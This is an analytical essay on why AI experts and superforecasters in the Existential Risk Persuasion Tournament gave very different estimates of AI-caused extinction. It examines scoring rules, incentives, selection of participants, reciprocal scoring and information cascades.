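The XPT answers are better evidence against a very large effect. Both groups' medians for extinction by 2030 were far below 1%, so the experts did not treat 1% as the smallest answer they could give. For 2100, roughly a third of the AI experts seem to have given more than 10%, judging by how evenly their answers were spread. People sometimes offer such figures casually, as Khan's 15% shows, but these experts had months to explain and revise theirs.

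The experts' median could still be too high, because it depends on the answers in the middle. If the 29 answers were spread as evenly as they appear to have been, about seven experts were already below 0.38%. Another eight, who answered between 0.38% and 3%, would have to move below 0.38% to bring the median down to the superforecasters' level. Eight people could plausibly have written 1% or 2% when they meant something much smaller. This would close the gap only if the superforecasters' estimates stayed roughly where they were.

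FRI also showed participants earlier expert estimates where these were available. If this affected the answers, it may have narrowed the gap. The AI experts had probably seen many of the figures before, but some superforecasters may have been seeing them for the first time and raised their own estimates as a result.

The definition of extinction may have affected the groups differently too. Karger recalled experts who said they were basing their forecasts on Ord's book. Ord's figure for AI covers more than extinction, so anyone who started from it and didn't adjust enough would give too high a number. A superforecaster with no earlier figure in mind was probably more likely to start from the XPT's definition.

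The experts' median forecast for catastrophe was about six times the superforecasters'. If the groups disagreed about extinction only because experts were counting takeovers that most people survive, they should have roughly agreed about catastrophe, which already includes any takeover that quickly kills more than a tenth of humanity. The confusion could explain the gaps on both questions only if many experts also counted takeovers with few deaths as catastrophes.

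## Do scoring rules and incentives distort the forecasts?

People who understand a question may still have reasons to give an answer they don't believe. FRI paid for some answers in the XPT but not others, and participants also had careers and reputations to think about.

### The Brier score

Forecasting tournaments usually grade people with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. A forecaster who says 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't.

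The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by stating their true beliefs. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is p and reports r. Her expected penalty is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p)

Her report has no effect on p(1 − p). The other term, (r − p)², is zero when r equals p and positive otherwise, so any dishonest report worsens her expected score.

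Some sensible-looking formulas lack this property. If the penalty were the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, not squared, someone who believed the probability was 3% and reported r would have an expected penalty of 0.03 + 0.94r, so she would do best by reporting zero.

### Why it fails for extinction

The proof assumes that the forecast will be scored whether or not the event happens. Nobody will be around to score it after human extinction, so the term p(1 − r)² drops out and the forecaster only has to minimize (1 − p)r². That is smallest when r is zero, whatever she believes. Even someone who was 99% sure of extinction would do best by reporting that it was impossible. Every other proper scoring rule has the same problem, because forecasts can only be scored if humanity survives.

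Paying forecasters by their scores would give the most worried people the strongest incentive to understate the risk. If humanity survives, a forecast of zero receives no squared-error penalty, while an honest forecast of 3% receives a penalty of 0.0009 and an honest forecast of 50% receives 0.25. Such payments would therefore lower the AI experts' forecasts more than the superforecasters' and make the gap look smaller than it is.

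Even if someone could pay out after extinction, the Brier score would do almost nothing to discourage forecasters from overstating or understating small risks. A person who believes 3% and reports 0.38% increases their expected loss by (0.03 − 0.0038)², or about 0.0007. At $1,000 per point, that is 69 cents. The increase is the same for a person who believes 0.38% and reports 3%. For someone who believes 60% and reports 90%, it is 0.09, about 130 times as much.

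*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) recommended a logarithmic rule instead, which grades people by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. Under that rule, reporting 0.38% instead of 3% lowers a forecaster's expected score about a ninth as much as reporting 90% instead of 60%, so small probabilities matter far more than they do under the Brier score. Anyone who gives zero probability to something that then happens gets a score of minus infinity. But this doesn't solve the problem for extinction, because the six superforecasters who answered zero would get that score only if humanity went extinct, and then nobody would be left to impose the penalty.

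### What FRI paid for

In the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, Karger said FRI set money aside to pay bonuses in 2024 and 2030 for accurate short-run forecasts, using a proper scoring rule. He didn't think this could work for forecasts about 2100, because it's hard to make people care about $10 that far away. At 3% interest, a promise of $10 in 78 years is worth about $1 today, and most participants won't live to collect it.

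For the long-run questions, FRI therefore asked each person for three numbers: their own forecast, a prediction of the superforecasters' answer and a prediction of the experts' answer. It paid for accuracy only on the two predictions. The 3% and 0.38% medians come from people's own forecasts, which earned them nothing directly, so a scoring rule can't have pushed the medians towards zero. But people also had no direct financial reason to make their own forecasts careful or honest.

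Predicting what superforecasters and experts think may have led some participants to move their own answers closer to those predictions, which would have narrowed the gap between the two groups.

FRI awarded prizes for persuasive rationales to the people whose comments and explanations their teammates voted most useful. While superforecasters and experts were still in separate teams, a superforecaster who thought the risk was 20% had to win votes from teammates who mostly thought it was below 1%. The prizes may therefore have encouraged people to make arguments their own side already liked.

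### How reciprocal scoring works

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposed paying people to predict other forecasters' answers when nobody can settle a question in time. The organisers recruit people with strong forecasting records and split them into two teams. Each person predicts the other team's median forecast, and those who come closest win the most money. The organisers can score the predictions the same day, even for a question about 2100.

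Rewarding forecasters for giving the same answer doesn't obviously make them think about the truth. Karger and colleagues give the example of Anna, Bob and Charlie, who must say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They can answer zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. They win a prize only if all three give the same answer. All three answering zero is a stable outcome, because anyone who switched alone would lose the prize. The same is true if they all answer 100 million or all answer 500 million.

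Now suppose Anna always does the serious work, and Bob and Charlie know that someone in the group will. If they also believe that serious work would lead everyone to the same answer, they can win only by doing it too, so 500 million is the only stable outcome.

The paper also has a mathematical model in which forecasters care about both the truth and the prize. By making an effort, each one gets her own estimate of the answer, which is right on average and becomes more precise the harder she works. If α is how much she cares about the truth and π is the size of the prize, her best forecast is

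[α/(α + π)] × (her estimate of the truth) + [π/(α + π)] × (her estimate of the others' average forecast)

Because the others' estimates are also right on average, her best guess at their average is her own estimate. Both parts of the formula then give the same number, so she reports what she believes. A bigger prize gives her a reason to work harder.

This no longer holds if she expects the others to be biased. If she thinks their average will be too high by b, her best forecast is too high by [π/(α + π)] × b, and a bigger prize increases the distortion. So the quality of the people she has to predict matters a lot. Karger said that someone paid to predict a random New Yorker's view on a complex topic might answer 50%. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* makes a similar point about tournaments with many weak forecasters, where strong forecasters would predict the answer the weak ones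 give, and everyone would end up giving it.

To remedy this, Karger and colleagues suggest using superforecasters, who know that the other participants are good forecasters. They also suggest keeping team membership anonymous, so that friends on opposite teams can't coordinate their answers, and requiring everyone to contribute visibly to discussions, so that nobody can leave the work to others.

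They also worry that a forecaster who knows something the other team doesn't would earn more by ignoring it. They propose large teams as a solution. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the same information, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%. This works for an obscure article but less well for an insight that takes years of specialist work. If each person's chance were 1%, the whole team would miss it about 60% of the time.

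The XPT also differed from the model in a basic way, because the two groups didn't expect serious work to lead everyone to the same answer. Their medians were still far apart after months of discussion. A superforecaster who believed 0.1% but understood the experts well would have predicted 3% for them and won money for it, while still believing 0.1%. In that setting, reciprocal scores mostly measure how well people know one another's opinions.

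### Does it track accuracy?

In June 2021, Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring on ten questions about topics such as COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices at the end of that month. They randomly divided 1,284 people into three groups of similar size. In one group, $100 prizes went to the people whose forecasts came closest to what happened. In another, they went to those who came closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters. In the third, the winners were drawn at random.

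People paid to predict the superforecasters' forecasts, a method called reciprocal scoring, were almost as accurate as people paid to predict the outcomes. Their median errors were −0.52 and −0.53 on a standardised scale where lower is better, compared with −0.34 for people with no incentive to be accurate. Reciprocal scoring did slightly worse on a second measure, which graded the whole range of outcomes people thought possible (−0.51 against −0.61). The two paid groups spent similar amounts of time on the survey, so predicting other people's forecasts doesn't seem to have reduced their effort.

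This is good evidence that the method works when the people being predicted are accurate. The panel's median error was −0.87, much better than any of the three groups, so anyone who thought like a superforecaster was likely to get closer to the truth. For human extinction from AI by 2100, nobody knows whether the people being predicted are accurate. The experiment also had a horizon of less than four weeks and did not include anything like a one-off catastrophe.

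Reciprocal scores can also be used to identify good forecasters quickly. Telling the Future's *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* estimates that it takes about 100 questions to reliably tell skilled forecasters from lucky ones, and reports that the Good Judgment Project needed nine months to do it. According to Hadshar, some evidence suggests that people who predict others' forecasts well are also more accurate on short-range questions, but it's unclear whether this holds for long-range ones.

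A common objection is that the method rewards people for guessing the consensus. If the true risk were 20% and one AI expert had good reasons to think so, she would still earn the most by predicting the two groups' actual medians, and her score would not reflect her better estimate of the risk.

Agreement between teams can also be misleading. In a second study, Karger and colleagues had two teams of a dozen strong forecasters estimate how various policies would affect US deaths from COVID-19, and the teams' estimates were similar. Astral Codex Ten compared the estimates with the results of a well-known scientific paper. It said that even a perfect match wouldn't be very impressive, because the forecasters could have found the paper and copied its results.

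### Reciprocal scores in the XPT

In both groups, the people who best predicted others' answers gave lower estimates of catastrophe and extinction. The table compares the top fifth of each group, 16 superforecasters and five AI experts, with the group as a whole.

| Median forecast | All superforecasters | Top fifth of superforecasters | All AI experts | Top fifth of AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
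| AI extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 0.002% | 1.1% | 0.08% |
| AI extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 0.088% | 3% | 0.24% |
| AI catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 0.46% | 5% | 0.5% |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 1.82% | 12% | 3% |

The top AI experts' forecasts were much closer to those of superforecasters than to those of other AI experts. Their median for extinction by 2100 was less than a tenth of that of all AI experts, and lower than that of all superforecasters. On catastrophe by 2050, the top fifths of the two groups nearly agreed. But on extinction by 2050, the top experts' median was 40 times the top superforecasters' median, slightly more than the 37-fold difference between the full groups.

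If people who predict others well are better forecasters in general, these results favour the lower estimates. But less worried people could also score better without any special insight, because people tend to assume that others think as they do, and most XPT participants gave low estimates. Under that assumption, someone who puts the risk at 0.4% will be almost exactly right about the superforecasters, while someone who puts it at 30% will be badly wrong about both groups.

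The way of measuring errors could add to this. Suppose the penalty is the squared difference in percentage points. If the experts' figure is 3%, a prediction of zero is off by three points and a prediction of 20% is off by 17, so the penalty for the high guess is 32 times as large. Very low guesses would receive only a small penalty even when they were wrong by a factor of a thousand.

Superforecasters had better reciprocal scores than experts overall, but only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters' forecasts. The two groups were about equally good at predicting experts' forecasts. Hadshar suggests that superforecasters may have done better because they are a fairly small community whose members have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another. That would help them guess what other superforecasters think about AI without making them better at judging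 AI itself. For the same reason, the five best-scoring AI experts may have been the ones who knew the forecasting community well or shared its outlook.

### Are worried people looking for confirmation?

In their 2025 journal paper, Karger and colleagues offer a psychological explanation for why the two sides disagreed so much and hardly changed their views. They argue that this is less puzzling if people were looking for evidence to support what they already believed, rather than weighing it impartially. The risk of soon being embarrassed by a bad forecast keeps this tendency in check when the question is about next year, but not when it is about 2100.

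Their two main pieces of evidence are that the people most worried about AI gave extreme answers to long-range questions but not to short-range ones, and that these people overestimated how high other people's long-range AI forecasts would be. Karger described the short-range result in his 2024 interview: when FRI compared the most worried third of participants with the least worried third, it found few short-range questions on which the two groups' medians were very different.

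The theory fits both findings, but so do other explanations. One would also expect short-range agreement if AI is safe for now and becomes dangerous once it passes some level of ability. A worried expert in 2022 who thought systems that capable were decades away would have had no reason to predict anything unusual for 2024.

Small differences between forecasts in the short run can also become enormous later. If one person expects some measure of AI progress to grow by 5% a year and another expects 15%, their forecasts differ by only 20% after two years, but by a factor of about 1,200 after 78 years. Karger said that it's hard to tell a flat line from an exponential curve near the start.

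The short-range questions also left out much of what the groups disagreed about. Two people can expect the same spending on AI training next year and still disagree about whether anyone will learn to control very powerful systems or whether governments will regulate them in time.

The overestimates of other people's forecasts are harder to dismiss, because FRI paid people to get these right. These overestimates show that the most worried participants misjudged how unusual their views were. But they could have made this mistake without a biased search for evidence. An honest person who finds an argument convincing will naturally expect it to convince others. The worried participants may also have been thinking of their own colleagues, some of whom were probably more worried than the experts who joined the XPT.

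The questions settled so far don't decide the matter. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 of them and finds that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall. The institute's shorter review of the same questions reports no correlation between accuracy and views on existential risk. This counts against the idea that worried people are bad forecasters in general. But Karger and colleagues' theory that worried people go wrong only when feedback is far away predicts the same result.

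A better test would be to track the same people's forecasts as powerful AI gets closer. If worried people make extreme forecasts only when nobody can check them, their forecasts for the coming year should stay moderate. If they are instead worried about a particular level of AI ability, those forecasts should become more extreme once they expect AI to reach that level within the year.

The theory also applies to both sides. A superforecaster who says 0.38% is no more likely to be embarrassed in 2100 than an expert who says 3%, and could just as easily have spent four months looking for reasons to keep that forecast. Calling the high forecasts extreme assumes that the middle of the group is roughly right, which is part of what the two sides disagree about.

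### Reputation, funding and jobs

Some worried experts might have exaggerated on purpose. Before the XPT began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock warned that if policymakers ignored any risk below, say, 1%, researchers would be tempted to push their estimates above that line. They predicted that people who thought a catastrophe was close would be the most willing to overstate the risk, and would insist that their estimates were sincere. That last prediction is hard to test, because honest people would insist on the same thing.

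The XPT gives some evidence against deliberate exaggeration. Participants who inflated their own forecasts, which were unpaid, would still have had a financial reason to predict other participants' forecasts accurately. But the most worried participants overestimated other participants' forecasts, which suggests that they sincerely thought the risk was high and expected others to agree.

Money could influence people more subtly. Many of the experts worked on existential risk, and their jobs may depend on donors or employers believing that the problem is serious. It's also hard to keep doing a job you think is probably pointless. But an estimate of 0.38% would hardly put such jobs at risk, since the superforecasters also wanted AI to get the largest share of any extra money. Experts at companies that sell AI may have the opposite incentive, since their employers gain little from staff believing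 that the product could cause human extinction.

Superforecasters have a reputation for accuracy to protect, and most dramatic predictions turn out to be wrong. A superforecaster who gave AI extinction a 20% chance would probably get some teasing from other superforecasters every year that nothing happened. Superforecasters also had little reason to learn from their past scores how to tell small probabilities apart. Under the Brier score, someone who reported 0.38% on a hundred questions where the true chance was 3% would expect to lose only about 0.07 points in total compared with reporting 3%, less than the 0.09 they would expect to lose by saying 90% on a single question where the true chance was 60%.

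Reputational incentives have the same flaw as financial ones, because if humanity goes extinct, no one will be left to criticize a forecaster who put the risk at 0.38%. Both groups therefore have a reason to forecast low. The effect is probably weaker for the experts, because one who spent a career warning about disaster can say the warnings worked if it doesn't come.

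## Are worried people over-represented among the AI experts?

People who already worry about AI may be more likely to become AI experts and to take part in the XPT. If so, the experts' 3% estimate could be higher than the typical estimate among people who understand AI, even if every expert answered honestly and carefully.

### How a field can become worried without anyone changing their mind

Worry can make people more likely to end up in the sample at four stages. Worried researchers may be more likely to enter the field, since few people devote a career to a danger they don't believe in. Organisers may be more likely to treat them as experts, because work on AI risk counts as relevant experience. Sceptics who dismiss the risk will probably never write about it, so they need a strong record in AI itself to qualify. Worried researchers may also be keener to join a study about human extinction,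 and more willing to stay in it for four months.

Suppose 800 of 1,000 AI researchers think the risk is 1% and the other 200 think it is 20%, so the median is 1%. If 5% of the first group and 25% of the second go into AI-risk work, that field has 40 people who say 1% and 50 who say 20%. Its median is 20%, even though nobody has changed their mind.

The worried researchers in this example are five times as likely as the others to enter the field. Small advantages can produce a gap this large because they multiply. If worried people were one and a half times as likely as others to get past each of the four points, they would be about five times as likely to get past all of them.

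Weaker selection than that could produce the whole gap in the XPT. Judging by the rough spread of the AI experts' answers, about 22 of the 29 were above the superforecasters' median of 0.38% and about seven were below it. If the wider population of people who know about AI is split evenly around 0.38%, people above that figure would need to be only about three times as likely to end up among the 29, or roughly 1.3 times as likely at each point of selection. This estimate depends on the wider population really having such a low median.

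### Effective altruism

The clearest sign of selection in the XPT is how many experts had some connection to effective altruism, a movement that has long treated AI as a major danger. The Forecasting Research Institute found that about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with about 9% of the superforecasters. Recruitment probably contributed, since the public call for participants, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, appeared on the movement's online forum.

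LEAP gives a better idea of how much the decision to take part matters, because its organisers could compare the people they invited with those who responded. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found ties to effective altruism among 14% of the experts they invited but 28% of those who responded, so invitees with such ties were about 2.4 times as likely to respond as the rest. The deliberately broad definition of these ties included people whose employers had received money connected with the movement, and anyone whose work focused on AI safety or existential risk, whether or not they thought of themselves as effective altruists.

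Attending a meetup is also a loose measure, because someone can go once out of curiosity and leave unconvinced. The 42% covers all 80 XPT experts, including those on nuclear weapons and climate, so the share among the AI experts may have been higher or lower.

If 42% of the 29 AI experts had attended a meetup, that would be about 12 people. Even if those 12 gave the highest answers, leaving them out would lower the median only to around 0.5% to 0.8%, still above the superforecasters' 0.38%. For the median to fall to the superforecasters' level, at least 16 of the 29 would have to be meetup-goers who gave the 16 highest answers. The real effect was probably much smaller, because some meetup-goers give low estimates and some other people give high ones. Among Samotsvety's forecasters, for example, leaving out those who had been highly involved in the movement lowered the estimate of an AI takeover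 from 25% to 14%.

For its 2023 follow-up study, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) set out to recruit two groups of 11 people with strongly opposing views, according to *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*. It found the worried group through recommendations from the effective altruism community and from staff at Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that funded the project. Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters. This was a sensible way to study the disagreement, but because participants were chosen for their views, the gap between the groups can't show how common either view is among people who know about AI.

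### Dropouts and personality

Experts also dropped out of the XPT much more often than superforecasters did (about 51% compared with 19%). This probably distorted the 3% figure less than the dropout rate suggests, because the final median includes forecasts from 29 of the 32 AI experts. Some of those 29 forecasts must come from people who left early, unless the AI experts were far more likely to stay than the other experts.

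Dropouts could have affected the debates more. If the less worried experts tended to leave first, superforecasters in the later stages would mostly have argued with the more worried ones. They would have been less likely to hear from an AI specialist who shared their doubts, and the two sides would have looked further apart than they were at the start.

A reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the results thought the dropout rates pointed to a difference in personality. Superforecasters already enter forecasting tournaments in their spare time, so joining another is fairly normal for them, but it's a strange decision for an expert with a demanding job. The high dropout rate suggests that many experts had second thoughts. Those who joined anyway may be unusually high in openness, the personality trait that includes a taste for unconventional ideas. The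 commenter guessed that openness also makes people more likely to accept arguments that AI could cause human extinction this century, and expected the worried participants to score higher on neuroticism, which can include a general sense that the world is dangerous.

Participants who gave higher estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give higher estimates for nuclear weapons and biological threats, which is a little evidence that some people see more danger everywhere. But a belief that bears on all three risks could produce the same pattern without any difference in personality. For example, someone who thinks governments usually respond badly to new dangers has a reason to worry about all of them.

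The explanation also fits poorly with how little the experts changed their minds over four months of hearing the superforecasters' arguments, since people who are very open to new ideas should be open to those arguments too. Participants may also have dropped out or stayed for reasons that have little to do with fear of AI. One recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast and then waiting, often for more than a week, for teammates' comments, by which time they had forgotten most of the details. Another kept going because of a promise to finish, an interest in seeing more forecasting done, and the money.

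The personality explanation remains untested. The commenter suggested giving every participant a personality questionnaire and adding a third group of academics who work on unrelated subjects and whose time is about as valuable as the experts'. If the academics who agreed to join also gave high estimates, that would suggest willingness to join such a tournament matters more than knowledge of AI.

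### What broader samples of experts say

If selection explains most of the gap, a less selected group of AI researchers should give lower estimates. The conference authors surveyed by Grace and colleagues are such a group, because they didn't have to work on AI risk or seek out a study about it. The organisers emailed everyone they could find who had published at six leading venues in 2022. They described the survey vaguely, so that people with strong views about AI's dangers would have no special reason to open it. They also offered $50, after a pilot showed that many more people replied when offered a reward.

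The median estimate was nevertheless 5% for extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment, both with and without a 100-year limit. As a group, the respondents don't look alarmist, either. About 68% thought that good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, and 55% said that people's concerns about future AI risks come from misunderstandings of AI research "to a large extent" or "almost entirely".

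Only 15% of the people contacted took part, so worried researchers may still have been more likely to reply. That rate is fairly normal, since surveys sent to more than 20,000 people tend to get about 10%. Grace and colleagues looked for signs of bias and found none that would change the results much, but such checks can't rule bias out. Murphy and colleagues cite an earlier example, a 2014 survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom in which specialists in theoretical AI were more likely to respond and more worried about AI's effects.

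A rough calculation suggests how much bias it would take for the median among everyone contacted to be 1%. On the question about future AI advances, the middle half of the answers spanned 19 percentage points, probably from 1% to 20%, since people like round numbers. If so, about a quarter of the respondents said 1% or less. People with such low estimates would have to make up half of everyone contacted, which means they would have to be a third as likely to reply as the rest, with response rates of, say, 7.5% and 22.5%. A difference that large is possible, given what happened with effective altruists in LEAP, but a median of 1% would still be well above 0.38%.

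The comparison is imperfect because the survey's question also counts futures in which people survive but permanently lose control. If most of the 5% came from those futures, the researchers might not disagree with the superforecasters about extinction at all. But for the two groups to agree, extinction could account for only about one-thirteenth of the 5%, and it seems unlikely that the typical researcher had such a lopsided split in mind. A stronger objection is that the survey asked for percentages, which may lead people to overstate small risks.

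LEAP's broader panel gives more support to the selection explanation. Its median expert in 2026 put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 at 5%, compared with 12% for the XPT's AI experts. If selection caused all of that difference, and the superforecasters' 2.13% is the right comparison, selection would account for about seven of the ten percentage points between the groups in the XPT.

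Both assumptions are doubtful. LEAP includes economists and policy researchers, who may give lower estimates because they know less about AI or because they know more about how societies adapt to new technology. LEAP's slightly different wording and its lack of team debates may also have affected the figure.

The panels are also hard to compare because the studies were four years apart. LEAP's experts gave much higher estimates when they assumed rapid progress. AI did advance quickly after 2022, so the XPT's experts might have given a higher figure in 2026 than in 2022. If so, comparing 5% with 12% understates how different the two panels are. But four years of living with capable AI systems may have reassured some of them. LEAP's lower figure is what one would expect if the XPT's experts were unusually worried, but we can't tell from it how much of the gap this explains.

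LEAP has its own selection problems. By autumn 2025, about 7% of the experts on its main lists had completed a survey, including about 11% of policy researchers but only 3.5% of people in industry. Murphy and colleagues tried to correct for such differences by giving over-represented groups less weight. This reduced the weighted share of experts with ties to effective altruism from 28% to 12%, but the results hardly changed.

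That is reassuring about LEAP's first three surveys, but they covered topics such as electricity use, mathematics and AI at work, not mass deaths. Effective altruists and other experts could easily agree about how much electricity AI will use in 2030 and disagree about whether it will kill a tenth of humanity. Weighting also can't correct for differences that nobody recorded. If worried economists were more likely to respond than other economists, they would still be over-represented after economists as a group were given the right weight.

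### Selection in the other direction

Selection can also make estimates too low. People who think AI is safe, or who expect to make a lot of money from it, have good reasons to work in the industry, while people who think the industry may kill everyone have a reason to stay out of it. A survey of AI companies' staff might therefore find less worry than the evidence justifies, even if everyone answered sincerely.

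Staff at the leading AI labs made up 18% of the people LEAP invited but only 8% of those who responded. If they are less worried than other experts, their under-representation makes the panel's estimates of risk too high. But some people take jobs at these companies because they fear AI and hope to make it safer. In the first three surveys, Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between people in industry and other experts, though again the questions weren't about catastrophe.

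Superforecasters are selected even more heavily than AI experts, but in a different way. They earned the title through accuracy on short-range questions, where the dramatic outcome usually doesn't happen. Someone inclined to take dramatic possibilities seriously would have lost points on many of those questions and might never have qualified. This is a good way to choose people to predict next year's elections, but it could also exclude some of the people best suited to noticing if this century will be very different from the last one.

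Self-selection probably affects the superforecasters' answers much less than the experts'. LEAP invited 67 superforecasters, and 60 of them (about 90%) completed at least one of the first three surveys, so their answers are probably close to what the whole invited group thinks.

### Worried people may have good reasons

People may go into AI-risk work because strong arguments convinced them. Worried people would then still be over-represented in the field compared with AI researchers as a whole, but they would also be better informed. Grace and colleagues got higher estimates from researchers who had thought more about AI risk, which fits this explanation, but those researchers may have thought more about the risk because they were already worried.

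Researchers could test whether people were worried before they went into AI-risk work or became worried afterwards by asking doctoral students for their estimates at the start of their studies and again every few years. If the students who later went into AI-risk work were already more worried in their first year, selection would be the better explanation. If they started out like everyone else and became more worried later, the cause might be their new colleagues rather than anything they learned about AI. Even clear evidence of selection wouldn't show whether the first-year students had good reasons for their worry.

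Nearly all astrologers believe that astrology works, and nearly all seismologists believe that earthquakes are dangerous. Both groups consist largely of people who took the subject seriously before they made it their job, so this kind of selection doesn't show whether a group's belief is true. We know the seismologists are right because there is plenty of evidence that earthquakes kill people, and anyone can check that evidence without knowing why people become seismologists.

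No such record exists for extinction caused by AI. The short-range questions don't help much either, because the Forecasting Research Institute found that the XPT's experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate on them. In the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, Karger said that the experts might be biased towards high estimates, or the superforecasters might not know enough about the subject.

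If the AI experts were a random sample of people who understand the technology, their median of 3% would suggest that understanding AI tends to lead people to an estimate of a few percent. If many of them joined the field because they were already worried, the median is weaker evidence of that, and a superforecaster has a good reason not to move all the way to 3% just because the experts say so. But this selection effect isn't evidence that the true risk is 0.38%, and the superforecaster would still need to find something wrong with the experts' arguments.

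## Do AI-risk experts copy one another's estimates?

AI experts may have picked up their estimates from one another after entering the field. Someone who hears "about 10%" from ten colleagues may think each worked it out independently, when all ten got it from the same book. If the experts did this, the number of them who put the risk far above 0.38% would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

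### How a cascade starts

Economists use a standard model, the information cascade, to explain how sensible people can follow one another into a mistake. The model comes from *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992). A cascade begins when a person's best choice is to do what earlier people did, whatever their own evidence suggests.

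Suppose researchers decide one after another whether AI risk is worth working on. They all start out thinking yes and no are equally likely. Each has some private evidence that points to the right answer 70% of the time, and each can see what earlier researchers chose but not why. Anyone who finds the two answers equally likely after weighing all this goes with their own evidence.

The first two researchers each have favourable evidence, so they join the field one after the other. The third can work out what evidence they had, which makes it 84% likely that the work is worthwhile. Her own evidence is unfavourable, but it cancels out only one of their two pieces, leaving the probability at 70%, so she joins too. The fourth knows that she would have joined whatever her own evidence was, so he learns nothing from her choice. He is therefore in the same position as she was, and so is everyone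 after him, which means a hundred people could enter the field based on two pieces of evidence.

*Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) gives the chance that a cascade is correct as p²/(p² + (1 − p)²), where p is the chance that one person's evidence is right. If p is 70%, about one cascade in six is wrong. If the hundred researchers had instead shared their evidence and gone with the majority, they would almost certainly have been right.

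This model doesn't fit the XPT very well, because its participants gave probabilities. If the third researcher had to state a probability, she would say 70% with unfavourable evidence and 93% with favourable evidence, so everyone after her could tell which she had. Bikhchandani and colleagues explain that cascades generally don't form when people can fine-tune their answers, though they can return when people have only a few options or stick to round numbers. A researcher whose evidence should move her from 5% to 4% may still say 5%, and then nobody learns anything from her. The model better describes yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to work on AI risk.

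Cascades are also fragile. People in the model know that the crowd is relying on very little evidence, so a modest amount of new public evidence can reverse everyone's choice. The XPT's experts were much harder to persuade. Karger and colleagues found that four months of debate with superforecasters hardly changed the experts' views.

Copied opinions can produce this kind of stubbornness if people don't realise the opinions were copied. A newcomer might see ten researchers in the field and count each as independent evidence, right 70% of the time, that the work is worthwhile. She would then put the odds that it is worthwhile at about 4,800 to 1. If eight of the ten were just following the first two, the correct odds would be about 5 to 1.

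### Deference and group polarisation

Deference is simpler than a cascade. People who have no time to study a question adopt the answer of someone who has studied it, as most patients accept a doctor's diagnosis. This is often sensible, but when people repeat the answer as if they had reached it independently, listeners count one person's judgment twice.

People who discuss a question with others who lean the same way tend to end up leaning further. Sunstein (1999), in *The Law of Group Polarization*, called this effect, known as group polarisation, a striking regularity. In an experiment by Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2010), in *When Deliberation Produces Extremism*, liberals discussed political issues with other liberals, and conservatives with other conservatives. Both groups became more extreme and more uniform, even in their anonymous statements, so people weren't only changing what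 they said in front of the group.

Neither superforecasters' nor experts' forecasts changed much during the XPT, so the time they spent in separate teams before meeting can't have made their forecasts diverge much. Any large effect of discussion within each group must have come before the tournament, perhaps from years of conversation among people who work on AI risk.

Polarisation wouldn't necessarily raise the experts' estimates. Chicago Booth's *Polarization* describes groups judging how likely a product is to reach a sales target, on a scale from zero to eight. Groups that start with a median of six usually move up to seven, while those that start at three usually move down to two. If AI experts followed this pattern, discussion would lower the estimate of a group that started at 3%, because 3% is far below even odds. Discussion would raise the estimate only if the group's members saw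 themselves as more worried than most people and took that as the direction they leaned in.

### How many opinions are there?

A simple formula shows how much shared errors reduce the value of a large group. Suppose n people's estimates all have errors with the same variance, σ², and the correlation between any two people's errors is r. If r is zero, one person's mistake tells you nothing about anyone else's. If r is 1, everyone is wrong by the same amount. The variance of the error in the group's average is

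σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r)/n

For m people with independent errors it would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent estimates:

m = n/(1 + (n − 1)r)

| Correlation between errors (r) | Effective number, 30 people | Effective number, 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 7.7 | 9.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

With a correlation (r) of 0.5, thirty experts provide about as much information as two independent ones, and recruiting another 970 would hardly help. The effective number of independent experts cannot exceed 1/r, however large the group. In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) likewise found that dependent sources provide only as much information as a smaller number of independent ones.

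Experts' errors can be correlated even if nobody copies anyone. *Combining Overlapping Information* analyses experts whose opinions depend on one another because they share information. If thirty doctors see a fracture in the same blurred X-ray, their agreement is much weaker evidence than if each had looked at a separate X-ray, though there may still be a fracture. If the AI experts' estimates were equivalent to only a few independent ones, their 3% would be less certain, but that wouldn't show it is too high, because they could all have missed the same reason to worry more.

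Nobody knows how correlated forecasters' errors about extinction are, because measuring those errors requires knowing the true risk. There is some evidence from the XPT's short-run questions, where the Forecasting Research Institute found that the median forecast was more accurate than individual forecasts by roughly one standard deviation. The median couldn't have done so much better if everyone had been making the same mistakes. But forecasters who make different mistakes on short-run questions could still share a large one about 2100.

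### Evidence of deference

The direct evidence that people in AI safety borrow one another's views is mostly anecdotal, and much of it concerns timelines, or forecasts of when very powerful AI will arrive. *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you’re deferring to*, a 2022 post on effective altruism's online forum, suggested that people might be treating one another's timelines as independent when they all came from the same ten or so people. The number ten was only illustrative, and the post offered no data. It also suggested that estimates of the chance of doom might have the same problem.

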